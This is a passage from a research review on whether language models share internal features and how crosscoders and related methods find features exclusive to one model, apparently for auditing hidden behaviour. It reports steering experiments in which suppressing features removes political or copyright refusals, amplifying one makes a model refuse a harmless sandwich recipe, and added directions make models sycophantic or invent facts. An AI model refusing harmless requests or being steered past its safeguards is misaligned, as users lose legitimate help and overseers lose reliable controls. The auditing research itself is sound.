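Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested the conjecture under favourable conditions. They used five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron *i* in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The highest of tens of thousands of correlations will be well above zero by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

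$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

*M* is the set of the other four models, and *ρ* is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*. The bar marks the baseline, for which they first multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix. This mixes the neurons together but keeps nearly all the information. They counted a neuron as universal if its score *ϱ* was above 0.5.

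In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 1.3% in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These figures depend on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues admit is arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

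The low shares don't show that the models learned different features, because superposition lets two models spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. The universal neurons seem to be exceptions that each respond to one thing. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

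Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero to see which ones mattered. Silencing all the universal neurons, the few that recur across models, changed GPT-2 small's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means the model could lose about 94% of these neurons with hardly any harm, which is surprising enough to need replication.

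### Matching latents from separate dictionaries

Later studies compared the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model with the latent in another whose activations correlated most with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each latent most strongly, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

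Lan and colleagues then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the paired latents' directions were arranged similarly in both models. Each row in the tables they compared was a latent's direction, not the activation for an input. For the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The directions therefore lined up well after a linear transformation, but the distances between them agreed only weakly.

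These scores describe the one-fifth of pairs that passed the filters. The rest may include noise, real features with poor matches, and features that one model lacks, and the method cannot tell these apart. Lan and colleagues conclude that a notable fraction of latents are found in only one autoencoder. Their main comparisons paired models from the same developer, such as two Llamas or two Gemmas, and used at most 30,000 tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times in 30,000 tokens.

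Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, made a harder comparison, between two models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. Mamba-130M carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention heads. Both were trained on the same collection of text. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens.

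A correlation below 1 could come from the models' different designs, or from randomness in training the language models or the autoencoders. To separate these causes, the study also compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia.

| Comparison | Average of the highest correlations |
|---|---|
| Pythia and random autoencoders | below 0.20 |
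| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Two Pythias with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia | 0.806 |

The average for Pythia and Mamba is 0.319 below a perfect match. A shortfall of 0.194 appears even when both sets of autoencoders describe the same model, so about 60% of the total need not come from differences between models. Comparing Pythia with a second, separately trained Pythia adds 0.081, and changing the design adds only 0.044 more. More than 60% of the latents matched almost exactly as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia.

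Wang and colleagues also found that a weak correlation often doesn't mean a feature is missing. Latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, but a Pythia latent for kinds of books, treatises and other works had a correlation of only 0.36 with its best match, a Mamba latent for words about books, videos and events. These two latents respond to a similar theme but most strongly to different examples. After inspecting such pairs, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one design. They warn that methods for finding differences between models may therefore report many false ones.

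### One dictionary for several models

If separate dictionaries disagree even about the same model, one solution is to train a single dictionary for all the models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four base models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Training repeats these steps:

1. Find a point in a text at which all four models have just finished a token, and take each model's activation there.
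2. Use a separate encoder for each model to turn its activation into 32,768 strengths, one for each shared latent.
3. Choose 128 latents for all the models to use. Half of the time, the program scales the four lists of strengths to the same size, adds them and keeps the highest. Otherwise, it keeps the highest strengths of one randomly chosen model.
4. Use a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activation from its own strengths, and also from the strengths of each other model. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the errors.

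Each latent has its own direction in every model, but training pushes it to respond to the same text in all of them. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders that Ognev and colleagues trained separately on each model.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first trained small networks called adapters, which convert the activations of Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and Falcon models into a common list of 3,072 numbers. They then trained one ordinary autoencoder on these lists, with 32 of its 32,768 latents active at a time. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. This is an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either, compared with about 0.001 for random sets.

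### How much of the sharing is built in

The main objection to these results is that a high correlation is partly a result of training the dictionary to be shared. SharedSAE chooses the same latents for every model, which makes them active together. It also rebuilds one model's activations from another's latent strengths, which rewards similar strengths.

The most important control let each model choose its latents independently. All four models then shared an average of 59 of their 128 latents, compared with about 3 by chance. Ognev and colleagues also measured how closely each latent's strengths correlated between models.

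| Dictionary | Median correlation when models choose together | Median correlation when each chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.785 |
| SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

SPARC shows why the control matters, because SPARC looked the most universal until latents were selected separately for each model. Its median of zero somewhat overstates the lack of agreement. With separate selection, the Gemma model used only about 7,700 of SPARC's latents, but the activation strengths of those latents still correlated with the other models' at 0.74 or more. Ognev and colleagues found no measurable agreement outside that set.

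The agreement in SharedSAE also held on Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary was not trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72. In an earlier version, removing the reward for reconstructing other models' activations reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70 but barely affected how well each model's own activations were reconstructed, so the reward accounts for some of the agreement. The latents' directions, which depend less on how latents are selected, gave weaker evidence, with an SVCCA score of 0.34 compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

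In another test, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth, so the fourth model had no influence on what the latents stood for. The dictionary still explained about 98% as much of that model's variance as the model's own autoencoder did. A model from a different company, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, fitted equally well.

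The new encoder still learned to imitate the other models, so this test does not completely remove the objection. But an encoder can only use information present in the activations. If it can make a latent respond to the same text in a new model, that model represents something that distinguishes the text. This is better evidence that the models represent the same features than that their features match one to one, because the new model might have spread the information over several features, which the encoder then combined. A useful baseline would be how well a network with random weights fits the frozen dictionary.

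Kim and colleagues' results are more open to the objection. Their adapters had already learned to give the same text nearly the same list of numbers in every model, so an autoencoder given those lists would naturally activate similar latents. Kim and colleagues added an OLMo model after training the autoencoder and found the same overlap of 0.6, but its adapter had also learned to match the other models' lists.

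Kim and colleagues also chose models that were easy to align. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and a Llama model, and tested whether the map could pick out the right text from 4,096 options. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates. It succeeded less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Gemma, Mistral and Phi models, and Kim and colleagues excluded them. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models that passed this similarity test. Failing the test does not show that a model has different features, since another Gemma model fitted the SharedSAE dictionary well.

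### Latents that only one model uses

A shared dictionary can also be searched for latents that only one model uses. Ognev and colleagues counted a model as using a latent if it chose it for at least 0.1% of tokens. On a sample of 100,000 tokens, the latents fell into these groups:

| Models that use the latent | Latents |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None often enough to count | 19,190 |

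Of the latents common enough to classify, 79% were used in all four models and 8% in only one. But which latents appear specific to one model depends on the sample size. In a smaller sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents had seemed specific to one model. With the larger sample, only 305 of these still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and 593 were too rare to classify.

A model can also represent a feature that isn't among its 128 strongest. Ognev and colleagues therefore examined the encoders' raw responses for the 66 single-model latents that showed the least sign of sharing. Of these, 41 also responded clearly in the other models, and one more responded weakly. The remaining 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model. Gemma accounted for 21 of them, and some may be artefacts because its activations are on a very different scale from the others'.

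These 24 latents are a poor estimate of how many features are exclusive to one model. Training rewards latents that help reconstruct several models' activations, so a feature that only one model has may never get a latent. Such features could lie in the variance that separate dictionaries explain but the shared one does not, or in the 17% that neither explains. If exclusive features rarely activate, they would account for very little variance, so there could be many of them despite a figure such as 96.6%.

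### Shared features with different effects

There is weaker evidence that corresponding features have the same effect on what models predict. Ognev and colleagues described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's strongest examples, and the four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of them. They then added latents' directions to the activations and listed the 30 tokens that each model became more likely to predict. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This figure understates the agreement, because one list may contain an English word and the other its Chinese equivalent, but the effects are still far from identical.

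In a steering test with 12 latents, those for broad topics often had similar effects across models. Adding the latent for geological layers, for example, moved all four models' writing towards that subject. Latents that detect a particular kind of token, such as the name of a month, did not have this effect in any model. Two models can therefore share a detector that is of little use to an auditor in predicting what either will write.

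### When a missing feature is informative

A missing feature is more informative when ordinary models rarely lack features of that kind. Suppose a reference model has 10,000 features, and a suspect model lacks five of them for a reason an auditor would want to know. If an ordinary model also lacks 1% of the reference model's features, the auditor will find about 105 gaps in the suspect model, and one in 21 will be important. If an ordinary model lacks a third of them, the auditor will find about 3,340 gaps, and only one in 670 will be important.

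Using several reference models helps because the auditor can ignore features that only one of them has. In the SharedSAE counts, at least 87% of the latents used by three models were also used by the fourth. The 87% is a minimum because some of the 1,650 latents in the middle group belonged to only two models. Even so, four small models that nobody suspects of hiding anything could have over a thousand apparent gaps among them. Most would probably disappear on closer inspection, as most of the single-model latents did.

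An overall rate of sharing is also too coarse for judging a particular gap, because some kinds of feature recur much more reliably than others. In Wang and colleagues' study, the latents with the best matches were those for single words, prefixes, punctuation marks and digits. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler tended to have closer matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia. The measure may explain part of this trend, since two latents for the same abstract theme can respond most strongly to different examples.

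It is harder to tell whether rare features are shared. SharedSAE had 925 latents whose activation strengths hardly correlated between models, and a typical one was active 76 times in 300,000 tokens. Latents with correlations above 0.5 were typically active 1,359 times. But rare features can still be shared. A latent for the word "free" was active only 50 times in 100,000 tokens, yet its 15 strongest examples were the same in all four models. With so few examples, it is easier to confirm that a rare feature with a precise trigger is shared than that a vague one is missing.

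There is less evidence about features that involve values. Lan and colleagues compared groups of latents by subject, and those for emotions had some of the highest SVCCA scores, with 0.83 between two Pythia models and 0.60 between two Gemma models, though the groups were small (24 and 35 latents). Features for countries scored 0.72 in the Pythia models but 0.39 in the Gemma models, which was not reliably better than chance. Features for a subject may therefore match well in one model family and poorly in another.

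Ognev and colleagues searched SharedSAE for 13 kinds of concept that earlier research had reported, and most of the candidates failed their checks. Their examples of moral wrongdoing and of distress led to the same latent, which responds to negative words in general, such as "terrible" and "harsh". The models may still have separate features for wrongdoing, but this search did not find a shared one.

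Kim and colleagues trained probes on their common lists of numbers to detect refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and bias. The refusal probe scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones about 95% of the time, and it worked just as well on the OLMo model it had not been trained on. The sycophancy and toxicity probes were nearly perfect, but the toxicity test compared toxic comments with news articles, which differ in many other ways. The sycophancy test compared prompts that challenge an earlier answer with prompts that do not. These results show that the models recognise similar kinds of text, but not that they share a feature that makes them refuse or flatter.

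All these comparisons also used models that had learned from broadly similar text. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes a stricter test on models that each learned a different language and share no vocabulary, but it reports no results. Zhou and Salhan expect the shared features to include punctuation, numerals and brackets.

The features that matter most to an auditor may be the least likely to appear in separately trained models. Every language model must handle commas and dates to predict text, whatever its developer wants. Features for refusing requests or favouring a government depend more on what a company filters out of its training data and which answers it rewards. The copyright-refusal feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in OpenAI's model but not in DeepSeek's fits this pattern, since its absence could simply reflect a different company policy. To check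 for such features, auditors would need reference models trained to follow the same policy.

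## Methods that list the features found in only one of two models

A shared dictionary such as SharedSAE can miss features that only one model has. Listing them requires a method that sets aside what the two models share and describes the rest. The best-known candidate is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced to follow features from layer to layer within a model and also tried on pairs of models. They called the results on pairs very preliminary and did not understand many of the features the crosscoder produced.

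### How a crosscoder works

Researchers give both models the same text and record an activation from each at the same point. This is simple if the models split text into the same tokens, but one model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's program compares "1989" with "198" and, since they differ, adds the next token to the shorter one and compares again. Once the two stretches match, it pairs the activations at the last token of each. Jiralerspong and Bricken hoped that this last activation would reflect the whole stretch. For both pairs of models they studied, the program aligned just over 99% of 1,000 test texts. Most failures were chat texts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks.

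For each pair of activations *x*<sup>A</sup> and *x*<sup>B</sup>, training repeats three steps:

1. Each model has its own encoder. The program adds the two encoders' outputs and sets negative numbers to zero, which gives one list of strengths *z* for both models.
2. Each model also has its own decoder, so latent *i* has a direction *d<sub>i</sub>*<sup>A</sup> in model A and another, *d<sub>i</sub>*<sup>B</sup>, in model B. The program rebuilds each activation by adding up that model's directions, multiplied by the shared strengths.
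3. It adjusts the encoders and decoders to lower the loss:

$$\lVert x^A-\hat{x}^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat{x}^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms are the errors for the two models. The third keeps the strengths sparse. It includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

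A crosscoder treats a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same text. The feature's directions in the two models need not resemble each other and can even have different numbers of entries.

### The relative decoder norm

If only model A has a feature, its latent does nothing to rebuild model B's activations, and training should shrink the latent's direction in B towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

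$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the latent is exclusive to A, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 that both models share it. Here are three invented latents, for a model A with two numbers per activation and a model B with three:

| Latent | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | Relative norm |
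|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | (3, 4) | (0, 4, 3) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |
| French text | (3, 4) | (0, 0.3, 0.4) | 5 and 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Legal terms | (0.6, 0.8) | (9, 0, 0) | 1 and 9 | 0.10 |

The French latent still has a short direction in B. The loss discourages this remnant by adding the lengths of the two directions, which raises the penalty from 5 to 5.5. If the loss instead treated both directions as one long vector, the remnant would raise the penalty only to √(5² + 0.5²), or about 5.02, and training would do little to remove it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this alternative may be better when finding model-specific features is not important.

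In a crosscoder trained on activations from before and after a processing step inside a single model, the relative norms fell into three clear groups: features present only before the step, only after it, and in both places. The groups can be less distinct when the comparison is between different models. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on a Llama and a Qwen model and picked the 500 latents whose relative norms were most skewed towards each. The average relative norm was 0.89 for the Llama latents and 0.17 for the Qwen ones, so even these extreme latents typically had a direction in the other model that was an eighth to a fifth as long.

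### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. If a latent lowers the squared error by 1 for each model that has its feature whenever that feature is on, a latent for a shared feature lowers the total loss by 2, and a latent for an exclusive feature lowers it by only 1. The dictionary has limited room, so the crosscoder is more likely to leave out exclusive features, which are the ones the researcher is looking for.

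In February 2026 Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) to counter this. They divide the dictionary in advance into latents for A only (*I*<sub>A</sub>), latents for B only (*I*<sub>B</sub>) and shared latents (*I*<sub>S</sub>). The loss is:

$$\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} z_i d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} z_i d_i^B\Big\rVert^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

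The last term revives latents that have stopped responding to anything. Instead of a sparsity penalty, a rule keeps about 200 latents on for each pair of activations. An A-only latent has no direction in B, so B's error doesn't affect what it learns. A shared feature in the A-only part of the dictionary would lower only A's error, so it would no longer have an advantage over a feature exclusive to A.

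One drawback of this design is that the relative norm of every A-only latent is exactly 1 whatever the latent has learned, so the norm can't serve as evidence that the feature is exclusive to A. Another is that the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, and training pushes all of them into use even if the models hardly differ. The loss also doesn't prevent the two exclusive parts from each learning the same shared feature.

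### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data, where they knew which features were exclusive. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Of these, 102 were exclusive, half to each model. Each data point combined a few concepts. To imitate a different architecture, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map with a constant added. They counted a concept as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles).

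After training on 800 million pairs of activations, DFCs found more of the exclusive concepts than did standard crosscoders or an earlier variant that reserves some latents for shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for DFCs.

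DFCs also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept this trade-off, because further tests can remove a false positive but can't recover a feature that was never listed. Their argument depends on how many false positives there are and how well the further tests work.

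The artificial data were also easier than real activations, because every shared concept had exactly one direction in each model and one map linked all the pairs. If a real model spreads a concept over several directions, a DFC might well list it as missing.

### Llama and Qwen

The first real comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model.

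To check that the shared part linked the two models, the researchers took directions they had found without the crosscoder that make Llama sycophantic, malicious or prone to invent facts. For each one, they picked the ten shared latents with the most similar directions in Llama and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen's activations produced similar behaviour. For example, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. This supports the second premise, that researchers can match features across models, at least for broad traits like these.

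One of the Qwen-only latents represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It activated most strongly on texts about human rights and political dissent in China. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. When this latent was suppressed, it described the Tiananmen Square protests, the military crackdown and reports of civilian deaths. Amplifying the latent made Qwen defend the government's actions as maintaining social stability. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries.

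The features found only in Llama included one for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. After Jiralerspong and Bricken added the feature at half the highest strength they had seen in the training data, Llama put the United States first in every category.

They then steered each of the two main features on 30 prompts and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Amplifying the Chinese feature in Qwen increased agreement with the party's positions, and suppressing it reduced agreement. Amplifying the American feature in Llama had a similarly strong effect. Steering the other model had almost no effect in either case.

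Each feature also seemed specific to one country. When the American feature was amplified, the model praised the United States when asked to describe India, but this required ten times the feature's highest natural strength. A test at that strength can show what a feature represents, but it is poor evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the sibling of Qwen3-8B. It again revealed a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, this time in DeepSeek's model. Amplifying one of the features exclusive to OpenAI's model made that model identify itself as ChatGPT.

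The OpenAI model's other notable feature was the one for copyright refusals. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on 30 requests for material such as song lyrics and the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Suppressing the feature stopped the refusals, but the answers became much less coherent and the model mostly made up the text. They also tested 30 harmless questions. With the feature amplified, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

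The discovery of the copyright mechanism is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about it, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features.

### Translating a feature with a linear map

Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a way to check, without relying on the crosscoder, whether a feature was exclusive to one model. They used model stitching, training a map to turn one model's activations into the other's for the same text. The map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant, and it has no dictionary or sparse latents.

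To score a Llama feature, they translated its direction into Qwen's activation space with the map. They then steered Llama with the original and Qwen with the translation, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 means the two models' behaviour changed in completely different ways. They excluded features with no clear effect even in their own model.

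A score of 5 was more common among features from the DFC's exclusive parts than among the 500 most extreme latents for each model in a standard crosscoder. Many of those latents scored 1. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs. All the political features highlighted in the first comparison scored 5, as did the three features from the second.

However, many unremarkable features also scored 5. A random sample of Llama-only features with perfect scores included hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice. The Qwen-only sample included leap years, installing software on Linux and marriage customs involving dowries. Neither model is likely to lack these concepts.

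In one published example, amplifying a feature for floating islands made Llama write about floating islands, but amplifying the translated direction in Qwen made it repeat phrases about "the user". The feature scored 5. Qwen may have no similar direction, or the map may have translated the direction badly, and the score does not distinguish these cases. The published formula may make the translation worse, because it includes the map's constant when translating a direction. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel out.

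### How many exclusive latents mattered

Each exclusive part had about 6,550 latents, most of which did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken called a latent interpretable if Claude could use a written description of it to tell its strongest examples from random text at least 80% of the time. They then had Claude flag descriptions that suggested harmful content or other concerning behaviour. The last column of the table counts the features they selected as the clearest cases.

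| Model | Active latents | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The eight features are less than 1% of the 1,063 that were flagged. There could be more meaningful differences, since the flagging relied on short descriptions and was designed to catch harmful content. It could easily have missed a difference in mathematical ability, for example.

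Most of the flagged latents concerned general topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many had a similar counterpart in the other model's exclusive part. For example, Qwen had one for hacking techniques and Llama had one for exploiting software vulnerabilities. Both models refused similar requests, so these latents did not reflect a difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms. The crosscoder may also have learned a single shared feature twice.

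They found no such pairs for the political features. Llama had no exclusive latent for Chinese government positions, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism. This makes duplication a less likely explanation for those features, though a match could still exist among the dictionary's shared features or in the 18% of the activation variance that the dictionary did not explain.

### Different runs produce different lists

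Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with smaller exclusive parts and with different random seeds. The models were the same each time, so any change in the list of features came from the method.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | found | found | found | 3 of 3 runs |
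| American exceptionalism | not found | found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Chinese lending abroad | not found | not found | found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | not found | not found | not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Origins of COVID-19 | not found | not found | not found | 1 of 3 runs |

The standard crosscoder found only a broader version of the first feature, one for authoritarian governments in general. That latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

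The other rows show that a feature's absence from one list means little. If each run has a two-thirds chance of finding a feature, three independent runs will all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is one-third, they will all miss it about 30% of the time. Combining the lists from several runs would therefore miss fewer features, but it would also include more false positives.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

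Crosscoders start by building a common dictionary. Another approach is to take a concept from one model and test whether the other model's activations contain the information needed to reproduce it. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did this for image classifiers. Their method, RSVC, has four steps:

1. Take images that the models assign to one class, such as bluejays, and cut them into patches. Record both models' activations for every patch.
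2. Break the first model's activations down into ten concepts, each with a direction and a strength for every patch. One concept might be a bluejay's tail and another the sky.
3. Train a linear regression to predict each concept's strengths *u* from the second model's activations *A*<sub>2</sub>. The weights *w* minimise the following loss, in which the second term favours using few neurons:

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_2w-u\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

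4. On new images, compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the concept's similarity score.

The regression avoids an error of one-to-one matching, which can count a split feature as missing. Suppose the first model has one concept for a dog's ears and snout together, and the second has a separate concept for each. If the separate concepts vary independently and by the same amount, each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the combined concept, but a regression can add them and predict the combined concept perfectly. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that correlations can show that two concepts are similar, but not that one is missing.

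The researchers tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two networks to identify bird species and pasted a small pink square onto some of the photographs. The square appeared on 70% of the first network's images of one duck, the common eider, which made it a useful clue, but on half of the second network's images of every species, which made it useless. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The first learned a concept for the pink square, which could not be predicted from the second network's activations (the similarity was about zero). Two other concepts, for black-and-white plumage and for water in the background, had high similarity, so RSVC did not report them as missing.

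In another experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a network without any of the dataset's 169 waterbird classes, then retrained only its last layer, which chooses the species, on all the birds. The network's accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for one that had seen every class throughout. Yet the number of concepts with low similarity rose only slightly. The network may have approximated waterbird concepts using features it had learned from other birds. A model can therefore have a serious gap in its training and ability without a matching gap in its list of concepts.

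RSVC also tests whether a poorly predicted concept affects a model's decisions. For this replacement test, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's strengths with those predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activation and let the first model finish classifying. Worse predictions changed the classifications more, but only if the concept was important to the model's decisions. The test bears on the fifth premise because it separates gaps that affect a model's output from those that don't.

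In one example, the network ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer, a different type of network, were too high for images of weight plates and too low for images of people with gym equipment. The transformer seemed to have information about the equipment but no separate feature for the action.

Some dissimilarity comes from chance in training. Two copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on birds with different seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89, while two models with different pretraining averaged 0.80. More than half of the second pair's shortfall from a perfect score would therefore be expected from different seeds alone.

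### Finding inputs that only one model groups together

A second method for vision models does without a list of concepts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for groups of images that one model represents as similar and the other doesn't. For each image *i*, the method (RDX) ranks all other images by distance in each model. If image *j* has rank *D*<sup>A</sup> in model A and *D*<sup>B</sup> in model B, the difference is:

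$$G=\tanh\left(\gamma\,\frac{D^A-D^B}{\min(D^A,D^B)}\right)$$

Negative values mean the images are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. With *γ* = 0.1, a pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B gets a value of almost exactly −1, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets only −0.02. A clustering program then finds groups of images with strongly negative values, and the researcher looks at nine images from each group.

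In one test, the team trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with every 5 labelled as a 3, and compared it with a normally trained network. RDX found groups of mixed 3s and 5s that only the network trained on the wrong labels placed together, and groups of 3s that only the normal network kept separate. The team also measured how often two images from the same group were closer together in the model identified as grouping them than in the other model. This would be true of about half of randomly chosen pairs. For two versions of RDX, the rate was between 63% and 97%, depending on the direction of the comparison and how the team measured distance.

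The most direct test of a missing feature used a model that scores photographs of birds on 112 named concepts, such as spotted wings. The team deleted the score for spotted wings and compared the remaining 111 scores with the full set. RDX found groups in which the reduced version mixed spotted and unspotted birds, and groups of mostly spotted birds that only the full version kept together. A standard method that extracts concepts from each version separately gave nearly identical results for both, and none related to wing spots. When the team deleted other concepts, RDX also did better on average than the standard methods. But these models had one number per concept, whereas many features in a language model overlap in the same activations.

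Two models can also group images differently while containing the same information. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore sometimes train a linear map to align one representation as closely as possible with the other before comparing them. They compared CLIP, a general vision model, with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs. Before alignment, RDX found that only the original model grouped certain maples with autumn leaves. After alignment, that group no longer appeared. Both models could represent it, but the fine-tuned model gave it less weight.

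### What each method can say about absence

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but this does not mean that Llama lacks the concept. The other methods need similar caution, for different reasons:

| Method | What it reports as a gap | How the other model could still have the feature |
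|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | The latent's direction is much shorter in the other model | The short direction may still carry the information |
| DFC | The latent is in one model's exclusive part | The dictionary may have learned a shared feature twice, or the other model may spread it over several directions |
| Exclusivity score | The translated direction has a different effect | The map may have translated it badly |
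| RSVC | The other model's activations can't predict the concept | The information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear regression can't read |
| RDX | The other model doesn't group the same inputs | It may represent what they have in common but give it little weight |

RSVC provides the strongest evidence of absence because its regression can combine all the neurons in a layer. If the regression still fails on new inputs, the reason can't be that the other model merely splits the feature in two or represents it in a different direction. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC only on vision models but see no obstacle to using it on language models. However, RSVC needs a concept to test, whereas a DFC can propose thousands that nobody had thought of. Training can also create latents that falsely appear exclusive to one model, so a second method is useful.

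A researcher could therefore try to predict the strength of the DFC's Qwen-only latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party from Llama's activations on the same text. The prediction would probably be largely successful, because the latent responds to writing about dissent and human rights in China, which Llama can also recognise. In that case, the important difference would be how Qwen uses the information. Qwen connects the topic to refusals and official positions, and comparing what the two models represent would not reveal that connection.

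## Features that look missing because the method failed to find them

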